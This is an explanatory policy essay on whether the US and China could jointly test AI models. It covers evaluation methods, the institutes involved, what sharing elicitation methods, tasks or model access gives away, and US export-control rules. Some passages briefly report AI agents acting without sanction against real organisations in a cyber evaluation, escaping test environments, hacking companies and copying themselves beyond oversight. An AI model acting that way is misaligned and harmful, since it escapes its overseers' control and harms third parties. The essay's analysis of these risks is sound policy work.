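# Joint work with Chinese researchers on AI testing, and the security limits on it

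## What joint work on AI testing involves and who would do it

AI testing, or evaluation, means measuring what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Developers test their own models, and since late 2023 several governments have set up bodies that test them too, partly because a model that helps a programmer may also help a criminal break into a power company's network. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, do this work almost entirely separately. Some scientists in both countries want them to do part of it together, and officials have begun to take up the idea. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects a new dialogue between the two governments to include an exchange of best practices for testing models before release.

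Joint testing raises several security worries. Someone could use the work to steal secrets, such as model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever holds them run and alter it). A tester's techniques could help a rival improve its own models. Results could also reach a military, through a partner with defence ties or because the ability under test has a military use. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add sabotage, such as a hidden backdoor in software that both sides built.

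Joint work makes sense if it is feasible and worthwhile. Feasibility depends on whether the law permits the work, whether people with access to the models would take part, and whether such projects can survive a bad year in relations between the two governments. Good evidence on this includes the texts of the rules, the fate of earlier US-China scientific projects, and the tests that countries have already run together. A minister's statement of intent is weaker evidence because it shows willingness only at the time it was made.

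It is harder to judge whether joint testing is worth doing. It has to produce something that neither country could get by testing alone, and the gain has to exceed the harm from any leaks. A case in which two testers compared procedures and one of them found a mistake would support joint testing. Evidence against it would include a documented leak of secrets through a testing exchange, or signs that each side already learns enough from what the other publishes, which would make the risk unnecessary.

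### The parts of an AI test

To measure how often a chatbot repeats common false beliefs, a tester might write 100 questions, including one about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and put a correct answer beside each. These questions and answers form the question set. A large Chinese testing platform includes TruthfulQA, a public question set that measures the truthfulness of language models, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

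Testers then need a scoring rule. The rule might give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, but it also has to cover replies in which the model says it is unsure, or gives the right answer and then takes it back. If ten of the 100 replies are like that, the choice of rule can change the score by ten points, so two honest testers can report different results for the same model on the same questions.

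The tester also needs access to the model. Anyone who can use a chatbot on the market can test it by typing in questions, but testing an unreleased model requires its developer's agreement. Tests for dangerous abilities often also require a version without safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do if it complied. Access is easiest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, so testing a Chinese one does not require a Chinese partner. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

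Elicitation means using techniques that draw the strongest performance out of a model. The best-known example, as Bucknall and colleagues recall, is telling a language model to "think step by step", which made it much better at many tasks. Say the chatbot gets 62 of the 100 questions right when the tester just asks them, and 74 with that instruction added. Both scores are valid, but the lower one is closer to what an ordinary user sees, and the higher one to what a determined user could get. The higher score matters more for dangerous abilities. This is awkward for joint work, because a technique that raises a test score may also make the model more useful to its owner.

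Last, the tester writes a report, which should give the version of the model, the exact wording of the questions, the number of attempts, the score and its uncertainty. For a proportion p measured on n independent questions, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is about five percentage points for a score of 62% on 100 questions. If a laboratory in Shanghai reports 62% and one in London reports 66% on different samples of that size, the difference may be due to chance.

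A good report also covers whether the model saw the test questions during training, because that inflates scores. Testers therefore have a reason to keep their best questions private. A foreign partner who sees them could, in principle, train a model on them.

More elaborate tests have mostly the same parts. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or do harm, and a list of attacks replaces the list of questions. An agent evaluation gives the model tools and a task to finish. A human uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. These tests cost more than a quiz and usually reveal more about both the model and the tester's methods.

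### Four degrees of working together

The least demanding arrangement is to exchange published methods, which already happens and barely requires the two sides to talk. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, to test Chinese and foreign models in 2025. But publications tend to leave out private test questions and the more sensitive elicitation techniques.

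A further step is to agree on common terms and procedures, such as how to score a refusal, how many attempts a model gets, and which result should set off a warning. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an "AI incident". Companies can also adopt similar wording without any negotiation between governments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that closely follow those made by developers from around the world at a summit in Seoul that year. But similar wording is poor evidence that companies act in similar ways. AI Frontiers found that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them.

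In parallel testing, each country tests its own systems for its own reasons and may then compare methods or results. For example, Chinese and American testers could each put 100 questions about false beliefs to their own country's chatbots, then swap scoring rules and share only the totals, without access to each other's models. The weakness is that each side has to trust the other's totals unless it can check them.

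In a joint test, parties from different countries design or run a single test together, here on a shared system. The US and UK institutes jointly tested o1, a model from the American company OpenAI, in 2024. Such a test may require giving the partner privileged access to the model and the testing systems, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that a partner could compromise both.

The same paper distinguishes coordination from collaboration, which helps to sort these arrangements. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals "independently and in parallel". Collaboration means that they pursue shared goals jointly. Cooperation covers both. The paper uses the Seoul Ministerial Statement as its example of coordination because ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed common aims for AI without committing anyone to a joint effort. Its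 example of collaboration is the US-UK test. The paper acknowledges that scholars disagree on these terms, and they fit the four arrangements imperfectly. Parallel testing under an agreement is coordination, and a joint test is collaboration. Downloading someone's software is hardly either. Common procedures fall in between, because two sides may write them together and then apply them separately.

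The distinction matters because people who argue about "cooperation with China" on testing may mean quite different things. Neither Bessent's exchange of best practices nor the main Chinese proposal of this kind need involve a shared model. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), which sets out the Chinese proposal, calls for convergence on evaluation methods and on expectations for testing before release, with a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also complains that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. An objection to letting Chinese engineers probe an unreleased American model has little force against a plan like this, although other objections may.

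### The Western bodies

CAISI is the obvious American participant. It is part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on the most advanced AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2023. It gets access to models through agreements with developers. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

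The newer agreements, from May 2026, cover Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release that EIN Presswire carried in full, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from across the government taking part.

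CAISI's access would make it a valuable partner in joint work, but it would have to keep much of what it knows from Chinese researchers. The same release lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements, so the office that might compare methods with Chinese testers also helps the US government track Chinese models.

Money is another constraint. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary from October 2026, put the American centre's annual budget at 15 million dollars, against nearly 90 million for its British counterpart. (They call the centre CAISSI, with "superintelligence" in its title.)

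That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, which was also founded in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also studies "safety cases", which are developers' structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Britain invited China to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where it announced the institute, and drew considerable criticism for the invitation.

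Companies matter more than either government's budget suggests, because they hold the models. An American laboratory can join a test on an unreleased system only if the developer allows it. Universities and non-profit groups seldom have that access, but they can build question sets and study whether tests measure what they are meant to measure, and much of this work needs no secret material. US national laboratories could also take part. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) recommend that these laboratories help run unofficial talks, with more technical experts taking part. Both work at Sandia, a laboratory that works for the US nuclear security agency, so they are recommending a role for their own employer.

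### The Chinese bodies and their ties to the state

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is the closest to the government. It also has a leading role in the country's main AI industry alliance. According to IAPS, its testing platform, Fangsheng, checks model outputs for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". One of its question sets apparently also tests whether a model appeals for rights of its own. "Safety" on this platform therefore includes things that a British or American government tester would leave out, and shared terms would have to account for that difference.

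Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution that calls itself a "national-level new-type research institute" and says it launched publicly in July 2020. Its output looks the most familiar to a Western tester. It runs OpenCompass, the platform that includes TruthfulQA, and it published SALAD-Bench, a question set that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In 2025 it issued a framework for managing frontier risks, together with test results for Chinese and foreign models. But according to IAPS, the laboratory's primary aims are to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, so a foreign partner would be sharing methods with a laboratory that also works to improve Chinese AI.

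The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) differs considerably from CAISI, its apparent counterpart. It debuted in Paris in February 2025, after the national institutes in other countries had formed a network that initially left China out, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) recounts. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. Members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory test models, but the quality of their methods is sometimes unclear. The association's tie to the state is ambiguous. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, has publicly confirmed government backing, yet in 2025 the association had no dedicated staff or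 budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers.

Even its diplomatic role may not last. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published in the commentator's newsletter Geopolitechs, predicted that a new Chinese-led world AI organisation would take its place. That organisation has since opened in Shanghai, but this alone doesn't confirm the prediction.

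CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua University, where most of the academics relevant to joint testing also work. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the centre where Xiao works. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, has publicly warned that advanced AI could eliminate humanity. It would be misleading to call these people independent academics in the Western sense, because Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and research priorities stay in line with national goals, as Singer and colleagues explain. But these ties also mean that government officials listen to Tsinghua's experts, which is a reason to talk to them.

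The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another government-backed institute, has hosted many of the meetings between Chinese and foreign safety researchers. In March 2025 the US added it to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that may not receive items covered by US export rules without a licence.

Concordia AI is the hardest to classify. Singer and colleagues call it a Beijing-based organisation that began convening safety discussions in China, and a member of its staff helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the British government started after the Bletchley summit. None of this establishes how independent it is. Its independence may matter less in practice, because it produced the 2025 framework and test results with Shanghai AI Laboratory. A Western group that joined such a project would be working with a state-backed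 laboratory even if Concordia itself is independent.

No Chinese body has both CAISI's mandate and its role as a single point of contact. Lee and Hedlin write that oversight is split among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the science ministry and others. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public. But as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, published in The Indian Express, the rules give no outside evaluator a continuing presence inside a laboratory while it develops a model. A Chinese institute that wanted to include an unreleased Chinese model in a joint test would probably have to ask the developer first, much as CAISI does.

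## Arguments about what shared testing work gives away and what it gains

Even if the institutes on both sides wanted to work together and the developers agreed to let them, every exchange would give something away, and how much would depend on what they exchanged. Bucknall and colleagues name four risks and apply them to four areas of technical work to judge which areas two rivals could share most safely.

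### Four risks in four areas of work

Joint work could make the world's best AI systems more capable, perhaps at harmful things. It could also help a rival relatively more. If one country shares a technique it already has, only the other gains, so this worry is greatest for whoever is ahead. Joint work could expose sensitive information about other strategic technologies. To estimate how badly AI could damage a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, testers may need to know a lot about that infrastructure. And a partner could use the project to do harm, by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing computers that the other side provided.

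Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete. They also point out that a country might refuse to do research that advances dangerous abilities even without a foreign partner, so that risk isn't specific to cooperation.

The areas of work are verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as a developer's statement about which data it used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure covers the equipment and software around an AI system, from computing clusters to testing programs. Evaluations are the tests themselves. The paper's ratings are:

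| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival relatively more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

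Verification suits joint work because the parties can agree in advance which facts to check, so that each side ideally learns only whether a known claim is true. However, an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips also sees how the site is secured, and a partner who helps build the checking system could include a way to fake compliance. To address the second risk, the paper proposes developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols suit joint work even better, since they mostly write down what everyone already knows. Their risk is political, because states and companies have used standard-setting to serve their own interests, although the paper treats Chinese misuse of it as more the exception than the rule.

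Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations and infrastructure as the harder areas, but nothing scores above "moderate", and they do not measure how much leakage separates "minimal" from "moderate". They say that countries need not avoid the harder areas, but they did not study the specific benefits of cooperating in each area. Ranking areas by danger alone favours those that involve the least information, whether or not the work is worth doing.

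The rating for evaluations also covers very different activities. Research on whether a model has already seen the test questions, or on the theory of what a test measures, gives away little about anyone's systems. Even sharing general testing software such as Inspect seems fairly safe to Bucknall and colleagues, but sharing particular tests is riskier.

### How a test can help a rival

Sharing elicitation techniques is the most direct way joint testing can help a rival, because the rival can use them on its own models. These techniques improve a model after training and range from careful prompts to external tools, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute.

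A scaffold, meaning the instructions and tools that a tester builds around a model, can greatly improve the model's results. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models on office work in simulated workspaces. They completed between 0% and 8% of the tasks without extra guidance, and between 39% and 63% with a scaffold. The five best models were only ten percentage points apart, so the scaffold mattered far more than the choice among them. A rival would gain less from a shared scaffold than these numbers suggest, though. The unaided agents did badly largely because they lacked basic information about their surroundings, and many gave up within three steps. A competent engineer in Shanghai would supply that information without foreign help.

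*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) bears more directly on the real worry. In its experiments, a strong model worked out the structure of the task once and wrote it into a scaffold for a weaker model to follow. The weaker models' gains were large and reliable across 72 runs. A scaffold from a leading laboratory might therefore pass on part of the laboratory's advantage without anyone stealing model weights. However, the tasks were about what one person believes about another person's beliefs, which is very different from breaking into computers, and the weaker models still failed many of the hardest ones.

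Some elicitation methods aren't secret, such as giving agents more computing time, which anyone with a budget can do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates rose by up to 25 percent when AISI did this, with notable gains in cybersecurity.

A developer can also use a test to make a model better at the tasks it measures. The developer can train two versions of the model, run the test on both, keep the one that scores higher and repeat. If a program does the scoring, the developer can also have the model attempt the tasks thousands of times, with training that reinforces whatever earned points. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test of whether a system can help with cyberattacks, which could also help to train the system to do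 so.

A question set about biological weapons shows which steps its writers consider difficult, and the answer key may show how to get past them. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), which examines what unofficial US-China talks can safely cover, lists "unintended capabilities disclosure" as one of its two main concerns. Just by starting to red-team for a particular danger, a developer may lead others to infer that its models are close to posing it. Advice about testing that makes sense only for very capable models implies that the adviser has one. A rival who knows where the other side is weak can target those weaknesses, and one who is more certain of the other side's strength may take bolder risks.

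### A cyberattack test, part by part

Say a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a power company's office network and from there reach the computers that control the supply. A foreign partner might ask for any of six things: the test plan, the scoring rule, the tasks, the elicitation method, access to the model, or the results. On the same scale as before, with "high" added at the top, a rough judgement of each would be:

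| Part of the test | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival relatively more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal |
| Scoring rule | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal | minimal |
| Task set | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate to high | moderate |
| Elicitation method | moderate | high | moderate | moderate |
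| Model access | minimal | high | moderate | high |
| Results | minimal | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

The plan sets out which stages of the attack to test, how many attempts the model gets, how much computing it may use and how to keep it off the real internet. Most of this is ordinary laboratory practice. The plan becomes sensitive if it names real equipment, because readers then learn what the power company runs or what the government fears. The containment section may be worth sharing for its own sake. UK AISI has disclosed that during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

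A written scoring rule might give one point for entering a first machine, two for a second and five for reaching the control computers. A rival would learn very little from reading it. But a rival who had the same rule as a working program, attached to the tasks, could use its scores to train a model. The danger of sharing a scoring rule therefore depends on whether the tasks are shared with it.

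The tasks are simulated networks with weaknesses for the model to find. Sharing them gives away little if the weaknesses are old and public. A copy of a real company's network, or a flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed yet, would help an attacker. Either partner could also train its models on the tasks, which would make the test results unreliable for both. Secure testing environments may help. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations that keep the test data private during an evaluation.

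A rival stands to gain most from the elicitation method. Prompts and tools that make a model succeed at break-ins it would otherwise fail are close to being an attack tool, and the recipient only has to apply them to its own model.

Access to the model carries the greatest risk of direct harm, especially if the model is an unreleased version without safeguards. The partner could use it for real attacks, tamper with the machines it runs on, or train its own models on the outputs (distillation). Bucknall and colleagues rate the opportunities for harm in evaluations as moderate at most, partly because a partner would probably not go entirely undetected. The likelihood of detection is more reassuring for slow misuse than for a break-in that takes an afternoon.

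Sharing test results can be harmless or dangerous, depending on how detailed they are. A total score shows roughly how capable the model is, while the full log of a successful run contains every step of the attack.

In the test of 100 questions about common false beliefs, by comparison, the plan, the scoring rule and a question about cracking your knuckles are of no use to an attacker. Special elicitation matters less because the tester mostly wants to know what an ordinary user would see. Testers can use a public chatbot, and a bad result is embarrassing at worst. Bucknall and colleagues recommend subjects like false or biased content for this reason.

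Someone still has to decide what counts as false, and a technique that makes a model reliably repeat the approved answer can be used for censorship as well as for medicine. Guest and Williams point out that the Chinese government requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". They advise that anyone sharing a method for preventing misuse first ask what the partner would use it for.

The subject of a test matters, but what researchers share seems to matter more. Giving access to an unreleased model is risky whatever the test covers. Sharing a written plan for a cyberattack test probably gives away less than giving access to an unreleased model for a test on a harmless subject. Whether the law allows any of these exchanges is a separate question.

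Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, similarly want the two countries to discuss how to run tests without disclosing what the tests contain. In their example study, people with different levels of training work in a secure laboratory, with help from an AI system, on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance. The two sides could compare security rules and the choice of stand-in without revealing how their experts get the model to help.

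This is sensible, but it has a drawback that Knight and Singer don't discuss at length. Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe. If American testers know how to draw out an ability that Chinese testers keep missing, withholding the method protects an American advantage, but a Chinese developer could then release the model believing it is safe. Sharing the most sensitive part of the test may therefore do the most for safety.

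Guest and Williams instead sort tests by the type of danger. They would rather share tests for "evasive" abilities, such as a model copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control, than tests for offensive ones, such as knowledge of bioweapons. They argue that a rival could hardly turn a model's ability to escape oversight into a weapon against another country, but admit that methods for testing independent action could help anyone who builds AI agents.

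Since 2024 the distinction has become harder to maintain. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel writes that this year's incidents include AI agents that escaped their closed test environments and hacked other companies. An agent that gets out through a software flaw is both evading control and attacking a computer, so a test for one of these abilities will often test the other.

### The case against sharing, and the replies

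RAND's January 2025 commentary sets out the sceptical case, although it favours some engagement with China. Its central claim is that safety methods are often dual-use. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers can directly steer it towards freedom and equality or towards Communist Party ideology. Research into the inner workings of models, which aims to show that a system is safe, has in a few cases unintentionally inspired more efficient designs, which Chinese developers need because US rules restrict their supply of chips.

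Another argument is that if Chinese AI becomes more reliable, Chinese organisations may use it in the armed forces or in critical industries sooner, while it is still not reliable enough. Better seatbelts and brakes can similarly lead people to drive faster. American officials had a similar fear about Pakistan when they decided not to share a technology for controlling nuclear weapons.

This argument assumes that the leader has more to lose. RAND judged that the United States clearly led China in technical safety work. If so, Chinese testers would mostly be learning from American ones. Knight and Singer cite US government research that gives RAND's judgment some support. One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. Standard methods of getting around safeguards worked 94% of the time on DeepSeek's models and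 8% of the time on comparable American ones. But these figures describe the safeguards on products, and a company that knows how to test a model can still decide to spend little on protecting it.

RAND considers the counterargument that China's researchers will discover most of the same methods sooner or later. It answers that even a few months could matter, particularly if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. That is fair, but it applies to the benefits of sharing as well as the harms. If a Chinese laboratory would work out a method by itself in six months, sharing it today means six extra months of a more capable rival and six extra months of safer Chinese models. If independent discovery would take three years, both effects last longer. How fast China would catch up therefore affects how much is at stake, but whether sharing is a good idea depends on how much safety a method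 adds relative to the capability it adds.

Sheehan (2026), a researcher on Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it can't be applied as a calculation, because nobody has a unit for measuring either percentage, and a 2 percent gain in essay writing is different from a 2 percent gain in finding software flaws. Sheehan also doubts that America's lead is secure and thinks future breakthroughs in testing may just as well come from China.

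The seatbelt argument seems weaker for tests than for safeguards. A safeguard makes a system more usable, which may encourage people to use it. A test can show that a system is unfit for use, and Guest and Williams presume that few organisations would release something they know to be dangerous. But a test can also find no problems and encourage a general to use the system, which leaves everyone worse off if the test was bad.

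Some objections are more political and concern motive. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, says hawks believe China can drag out talks to prevent change while conceding nothing, and that the two governments mean different things by words such as "secure" and "controllable". He accepts much of this but argues that disputes over export controls belong in other channels, and that there are still enough topics on which cooperation would protect both countries.

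RAND's recommendation is milder than its argument might suggest. It proposes talks about risk management, incident reporting and the thresholds at which an ability should cause alarm, and it thinks Americans could learn from China, whose AI regulations all require some form of incident reporting. Agreeing on thresholds would fairly quickly raise the subject of testing, because each government would ask how the other could tell that a model had reached one.

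### What shared work could gain

The most common argument for joint work is that the dangers cross borders. A criminal in one country can download a model from the other and use it to attack a hospital in a third. On this view, the United States benefits when Chinese testers get better, because American criminals can use Chinese models too. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, adds a danger specific to rivals, which is that one government may mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Xiao's remedies include joint discussion of testing and better communication about incidents.

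That argument establishes a shared interest in better testing, but not that the two countries have to do the testing together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, lists "certain" risk evaluations among the areas where rivals can cooperate to mutual benefit. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, but they rated evaluations as one of the harder areas for cooperation and left the specific benefits for others to study.

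A more specific gain from shared testing is comparable results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that the question format and the scaffold around a model can change how safe it appears, and warns that the resulting errors could be catastrophic in tests of weapons knowledge. *ClawsBench* reports that capability doesn't predict safety. With full scaffolding, the most capable model took unsafe actions 23% of the time, compared with 7% for a model of middling capability. If an American and a Chinese institute publish different safety scores, the cause may be the models, the question format, the scaffold or the computing budget. Readers can't tell which unless the testers agree on their conditions or publish them in full. This argument for some form of cooperation is stronger than the general appeal to shared danger, because neither country can make results comparable by itself.

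Tests in several languages are another candidate for joint work. Bucknall and colleagues note that such tests need varied linguistic and cultural knowledge. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Mandarin, or in a mixture of the two. American testers can hire Mandarin speakers, so for the big languages, joint work would mainly improve quality and lower costs. Exchanging question sets would probably achieve most of that gain.

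Daniel Castro argues that joint red-teaming would also reduce duplication, according to a summary by ITIF, an American think tank. This seems the weakest of the claimed benefits, because two teams that test the same thing separately can catch each other's mistakes, even though paying for both is expensive.

Insight into the other side's models is a more valuable gain from shared testing, but a more awkward one. Most Chinese models have been open to outside testing because their weights are public, but that may be changing. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users. If that happens, an exchange with Chinese testers would become a more important source of information about what those models can do. But Guest and Williams worry about disclosing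 exactly this kind of information, and the country whose models are tested may regard it as a leak. An exchange can suit both governments only if each prefers that both know more, and military planners on either side may not share that preference.

The last benefit is less pressure to cut testing. Sheehan argues that if leaders know nothing about the other country's precautions, they will assume that it has none and hurry. This is plausible, but theory gives it only partial support. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models of technology races. An earlier one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, implies that more information about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. A later one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, reaches that result only when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. Both models treat each developer as a single rational actor, which may be unrealistic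 for large companies. They also concern information about capabilities, whereas Sheehan wants governments to learn about each other's tests and safeguards. If an American laboratory learned that its Chinese rival spends three months testing each model, it might feel able to do the same, or it might see a chance to get three months ahead by skipping its own tests.

The most valuable topics are often the sensitive ones. Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 topics for feasibility and value. Seven were former US officials with experience of talks with China, and the rest worked in AI safety or unofficial dialogues. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats ranked near the top on the combined score, and this is also the area where Bucknall and colleagues see the greatest risk of exposing secrets. The former officials were much more pessimistic about feasibility than the others and gave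 only two of the 12 topics a better than even chance. Kimmel found most of these people through his own contacts, so the poll is closer to a set of structured conversations than a representative survey. Still, it suggests that choosing topics only for their low risk of exposing secrets would leave out much of what practitioners want to discuss.

### Parallel action

Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", aims to get the benefits of joint testing without a shared testing system. Each country tests its models and adds safeguards for its own security, whatever the other does. The two then exchange selected information about new threats and about ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities. They discuss sensitive matters in the official dialogue and the rest in unofficial talks. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Neither side trades safety measures for other concessions, and Sheehan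 thinks the United States should walk away if China uses the talks to bargain for American chips.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, support a narrower form of shared testing work. They want technical experts to meet regularly to discuss testing protocols and red-teaming, with Chinese access to American models off the agenda. As a precedent, they cite the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its policy depend on the other's promise. They even say the two sides should not aim for shared norms.

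The main strength of parallel action is that if talks collapse, each country still has its own tests and its own reasons to run them. It also avoids the worst risks in the cyberattack example, because neither country hands over a model. It keeps much of the benefit of better testing at home and some of the insight into the other country's thinking. Sheehan expects American officials to notice in conversation whether their Chinese counterparts have thought hard about a risk, rather than to believe assurances that China takes it seriously. Experienced people can often tell, although a government that wanted to mislead them would presumably send someone who could discuss the risk convincingly.

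Parallel action is a poor way to check results. If each side tests only its own closed models and reports a total, a mistake in the procedure or a lie can go unnoticed for years. The two sides also need to test under the same conditions to get comparable results, which is hard to reconcile with MacCarthy and Schonander's advice against shared norms.

A useful small addition would be for an American and a Chinese institute to run the same harmless questions on the same open-weight model, under conditions agreed in advance, and then compare answers one by one. Since the model and questions are identical, a large and repeated gap would point to a difference in procedure. Neither side would reveal a secret model. The comparison would find errors of method, but it would not show whether either country tests its most dangerous systems honestly.

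Working in parallel doesn't prevent leaks either, because they can come from exchanging methods as well as from sharing a laboratory. Sheehan thinks ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens would be among the most valuable things to exchange. Guest and Williams would be wary of sharing such tests. If direct technical exchange proves too risky, Sheehan would discuss general approaches instead. It is unclear how general a description can be and still be useful to a tester.

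### What argument alone can't settle

The people who make these arguments are not fully independent of one another. Singer co-wrote both the article with Knight and the paper that sets out the four risks. Guest and Williams thank Siddiqui, one of that paper's two lead authors, for his input, and MacCarthy and Schonander build on both Sheehan and the Knight article. Their agreement that rivals can talk about how to test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from the same number of independent writers. They also agree only about categories, which leaves the disagreements, mostly about amounts, unresolved.

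A testing institute could directly estimate how much it would give away by sharing an elicitation method. It could give the method to one group of engineers and only the published literature to another, have both work on the same open-weight model, and compare their performance. If the second group does nearly as well after a few weeks, keeping the method secret protects very little. If the first group gets a large and lasting advantage on a cyberattack task, RAND's caution looks justified for that method, regardless of the general case for cooperation.

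Other disputes depend on how people and governments behave, such as how often visiting scientists copy files, whether a ministry tests more carefully after hearing what its rival does, and whether an exchange outlasts a crisis over Taiwan. Any estimate has to start from what happened when scientists from rival countries worked together before, because analyzing the parts of a test can't answer these questions.

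## What export controls and research security rules allow

US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. An American tester who emails a program to Beijing has exported it, and one who goes through its source code with a Chinese visitor in California may have done so too. Most of the rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EAR exempt most research intended for publication, so much joint work on testing needs no permission. The rules are much less clear for tests that stay private and for models that their developers haven't released.

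### How the rules treat knowledge

BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, covers every item in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere. Items include software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Information outside that definition isn't covered.

An item can be covered by the regulations without needing an export licence (§734.2). Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Covered items that aren't on the Commerce Control List are classified as EAR99. Much ordinary software is EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

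Two exclusions matter most for testing. The first, in §734.7, covers published information, which the public can get from sources such as a library, an open conference or a public website, and can pass on without restriction. It also covers an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to a foreign co-author or reviewer, provided the author intends to make it public if a journal or conference accepts it.

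The second exclusion, in §734.8, covers fundamental research. This is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. According to an older copy of BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research still counts if the paper is rejected, as long as the researchers intended to publish it.

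The exclusion covers what the research produces, but not controlled material that someone brings into it. For example, if a company lends a university its unpublished elicitation software for a joint study with Chinese scientists, the plan to publish the study does not exempt the software from export controls.

Under §734.13, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A conversation can be a release, and so can letting someone see a screen that reveals the code (§734.15). The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A laboratory in California could therefore let a visiting Chinese student run a finished test program without making a deemed export, but showing her the source code would be one. Whether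 that would require a licence depends on the code.

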